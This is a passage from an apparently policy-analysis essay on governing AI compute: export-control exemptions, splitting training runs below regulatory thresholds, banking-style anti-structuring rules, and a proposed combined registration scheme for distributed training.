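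The quantities are small. Tsinghua's 80 chips have the combined speed of about 25 H100s, less than 2 percent of the small-order limit. The sellers were mostly little-known Chinese suppliers, and Reuters could not establish how they had obtained the chips. Some of the chips may have been in China before the restrictions.

These purchases are more relevant to institutional exemptions than to the small-order exception. A university can do medical research in one building and military research in another, so an exporter can't tell from the university's name on an order form where the chips will go. The purchases aren't evidence that the small-order exception would have failed, because it excluded China and didn't exist yet when they were made.

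### What the 2026 export rules exempt

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies, formally removes the Diffusion Rule. It uses several of the seven designs:

- **Size:** Morrison Foerster explains that the license requirement for these data centers starts above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.
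- **Purpose:** Computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, is exempt because the bureau sees less of a security threat in it.
- **Institution:** The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not if the buyer's headquarters are in the United States and the exporter files reports.

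The recommender exemption will be hard to check. Modern recommender systems are neural networks too, and companies train them on the same GPUs as language models. A host that sees only power use and running time may be able to tell that a customer is training a model, but not what the model is for. To find out, it would have to rely on the customer's word or inspect the customer's software.

The official summary mentions no replacement for the small-order exception. A university hospital in Brazil may therefore need a license to order a single server with data-center GPUs, while an American company in the same city would not. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the hospital's order.

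China's proposed export controls of October 2026 would restrict open-source developers less. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, and it would not cover access to models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A regulator can easily check whether something is already public. But the exemption would protect a federated-learning library only once it is published, so its next version might need a license.

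The Diffusion Rule similarly exempted published models. It would have required a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP only if the developer kept the weights private. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that open models were less powerful than private ones, that none was known to exceed the threshold, and that publication had economic and social benefits. A developer could have avoided the license requirement by publishing a dangerous model, so this kind of exemption makes sense only while open models remain less capable.

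### The Sastry guardrails after low-communication training

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, supported the use of compute to govern AI but warned that it could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They proposed five guardrails:

- Exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing.
- Use methods that protect privacy.
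- Control compute only where the danger justifies acting before any harm occurs.
- Review the list of controlled technology regularly.
- Give every control legal safeguards, such as clear limits on officials' powers.

The exclusion of non-AI computing works almost as well now that low-communication methods can train language models over slower links, because it depends on what a network computes, not on how fast its links are. A protein simulation would still be excluded. The regulator still needs to confirm what a network is doing, and checking a sample of jobs on the project's server would usually be enough.

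The exclusion of small-scale AI is harder to keep, because a large training run can now be split across small sites. Rahman estimates that a developer could exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with $31 million of hardware at sites below every proposed registration limit. Exceeding California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take $3.8 billion. In his simulations, training over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as training in one place, which discourages developers from splitting runs but doesn't prevent it.

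The higher figures are uncertain. Rahman based his efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. He also assumed that the developer has enough good training data and can keep the operation secret for up to two years. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used about a twentieth of 10²⁵ FLOP. On this evidence, a scattered run just above 10²⁴ FLOP is plausible, but one at 10²⁶ is much more speculative.

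The guardrail can still work if "small-scale" refers to the whole training run rather than to each machine or site. A student's GPU would then be exempt in a small project but not in a huge one. The coordinator would have to do the counting, since they know the total. The privacy guardrail would also matter more, because without the coordinator's count, officials would be tempted to inspect every small machine.

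### Rules against splitting

Banks have dealt with splitting for decades. In the United States, a bank must report to the Treasury any cash transaction of more than $10,000. If it knows that one person's cash transactions in a day total more than $10,000, it must treat them as one. Breaking up transactions to avoid a report is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source.

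Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run among cloud providers so that each part stays below a threshold. Suppose the law bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a customer performs 3 × 10²³ FLOP at each of five providers. The total of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the limit, but each provider sees less than a third of the permitted amount. Kryś and colleagues suggest that traffic volumes and IP addresses might reveal that the parts are connected, but say this will be difficult unless the providers share information.

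The bank rule works because reports from different banks go to one office, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Computing has no equivalent office. Ansari notes that billing records don't cover machines that organizations own, and that a customer turned away by one provider can go to others, perhaps in another country.

The export rules contain partial solutions. Under the Diffusion Rule, every exporter would have sent certificates to the bureau, which could then have compared a buyer's orders. The November 2026 rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should catch an operator that divides a customer's work among its own buildings. It is less clear that two unrelated operators' data centers would count as linked if both served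 the same customer.

A shared record could be limited to each customer's identity and chip-hours, without code or data. The main design choice is how much use triggers a report. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s at full speed. If providers reported every customer who used more than 28,000 chip-hours a year, a developer would need to split such a run across more than ten providers to keep it out of the record. But a researcher who used four H100s all year would reach 35,000 chip-hours and be reported too. A lower threshold would make splitting harder but would also put more researchers in the record.

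For this reason, a large total should only be a reason to ask questions. A university might perform 10,000 unrelated small runs that together exceed 10²² FLOP without training a large model. The law should add up runs only if they contribute to the same model, for instance by exchanging updates or having their weights merged. It should punish splitting a run only when the purpose was to avoid the rule.

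Banking shows what can happen when enforcers give too little weight to why someone stays below a threshold. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of IRS investigations into structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid reporting requirements. The money had come from legal sources in about nine out of ten cases. Many of the people whose money was seized ran small businesses, such as restaurants and gas stations. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019. Researchers could face similar trouble if regulators treated every training run just below a threshold as suspicious, since a project may choose that size only to avoid paperwork it can't afford.

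Shared records would also miss people who use their own hardware. Rahman suggests looking at purchases, because splitting a large run takes more equipment than training in one place. It also takes more staff to install and maintain machines at many sites, any of whom might report the operation. He proposes rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Rewards would place little burden on bystanders, but they could attract false reports.

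### A combined rule

Several of these designs work better together. Suppose a country used the MIRI draft's compute thresholds but replaced its cluster rule and advance approvals with the following:

- Training runs below 10²² FLOP are free on any hardware, and computation that doesn't train a model doesn't count.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the coordinator registers the project, names a responsible person and reports the model's size, the planned training data and a running total. Training can begin immediately.
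- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, and deliberately splitting a run to avoid a threshold is an offense.
- Large data centers report the chip-hours of their biggest users, including their own, to one office.
- The knowledge-and-control standard limits participants' liability.

A **protein-folding project** does no training, so it would not have to register, however many volunteers joined. If the regulator had doubts, it could rerun a sample of jobs. The project would have to register only if it used its network to train a large model, and then only the training would count.

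This could happen in biology. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, announced in 2024, used about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the combined rule would allow. A volunteer project would need a special exception to train a similar model. The combined rule protects protein simulation much better than it protects the largest protein models.

A **hospital federation** that trained an imaging model would also be exempt. If it trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on slightly more than 240 billion tokens, it would cross the floor, and the coordinating university would have to register. Each hospital would only need to report its token count. Inspectors could compare the total of these counts with the server's records and visit a few randomly chosen hospitals.

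They could also check the hardware. Twenty H100s running at full speed for a year perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so a federation with one at each of 20 hospitals could not reach the ban's threshold in that time. They could confirm this from a list of the hospitals' chips, without opening any patient records. The coordinator would still have paperwork to do, and nobody has estimated its cost. A hospital might also underreport its tokens, but near the floor this would only keep a small run off the register.

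**Disguising a language-model run** as a medical project would gain a coordinator nothing, because the same thresholds apply to every project. If the coordinator registered a run of 10²³ FLOP but performed more than 10²⁴, it would use more than ten times the chip-hours needed for the declared work. The shared records could reveal this if the run used rented data-center hardware. A coordinator who divided the run into several registered projects would also have to explain why those projects exchanged updates or produced a single model.

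The combination fails if the developer uses its own hardware at many small sites and never registers. No data center reports the chip-hours, and the regulator has no server to inspect. Contributors who believe they are helping a scientific project are protected, so they have little reason to ask questions. This leaves the regulator dependent on purchase records and informants. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but not against governments, which can keep their staff out of reach.

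Officials would detect some of these runs under the MIRI draft's cluster rule, which counts small sites together when they share a workload. But they would still have to find the sites, and the rule's wording would also cover Folding@home. For a well-hidden run, the stricter rule adds another offense more than another way to detect it. It would help more with medium-sized clusters, whose operators would have to admit inspectors instead of just reporting chip-hours. Inspections would give officials more certainty, but the burden would fall largely on universities.

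The combined rule also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the regulator cut the floor to a third of its level each year to keep pace, the floor would reach about 10²¹ FLOP after two years, and the additional training that turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot would need registration. Keyboard and brain-scan projects are much further below the floor. A run the size of the brain-tumor project would stay under it for more than seven years.
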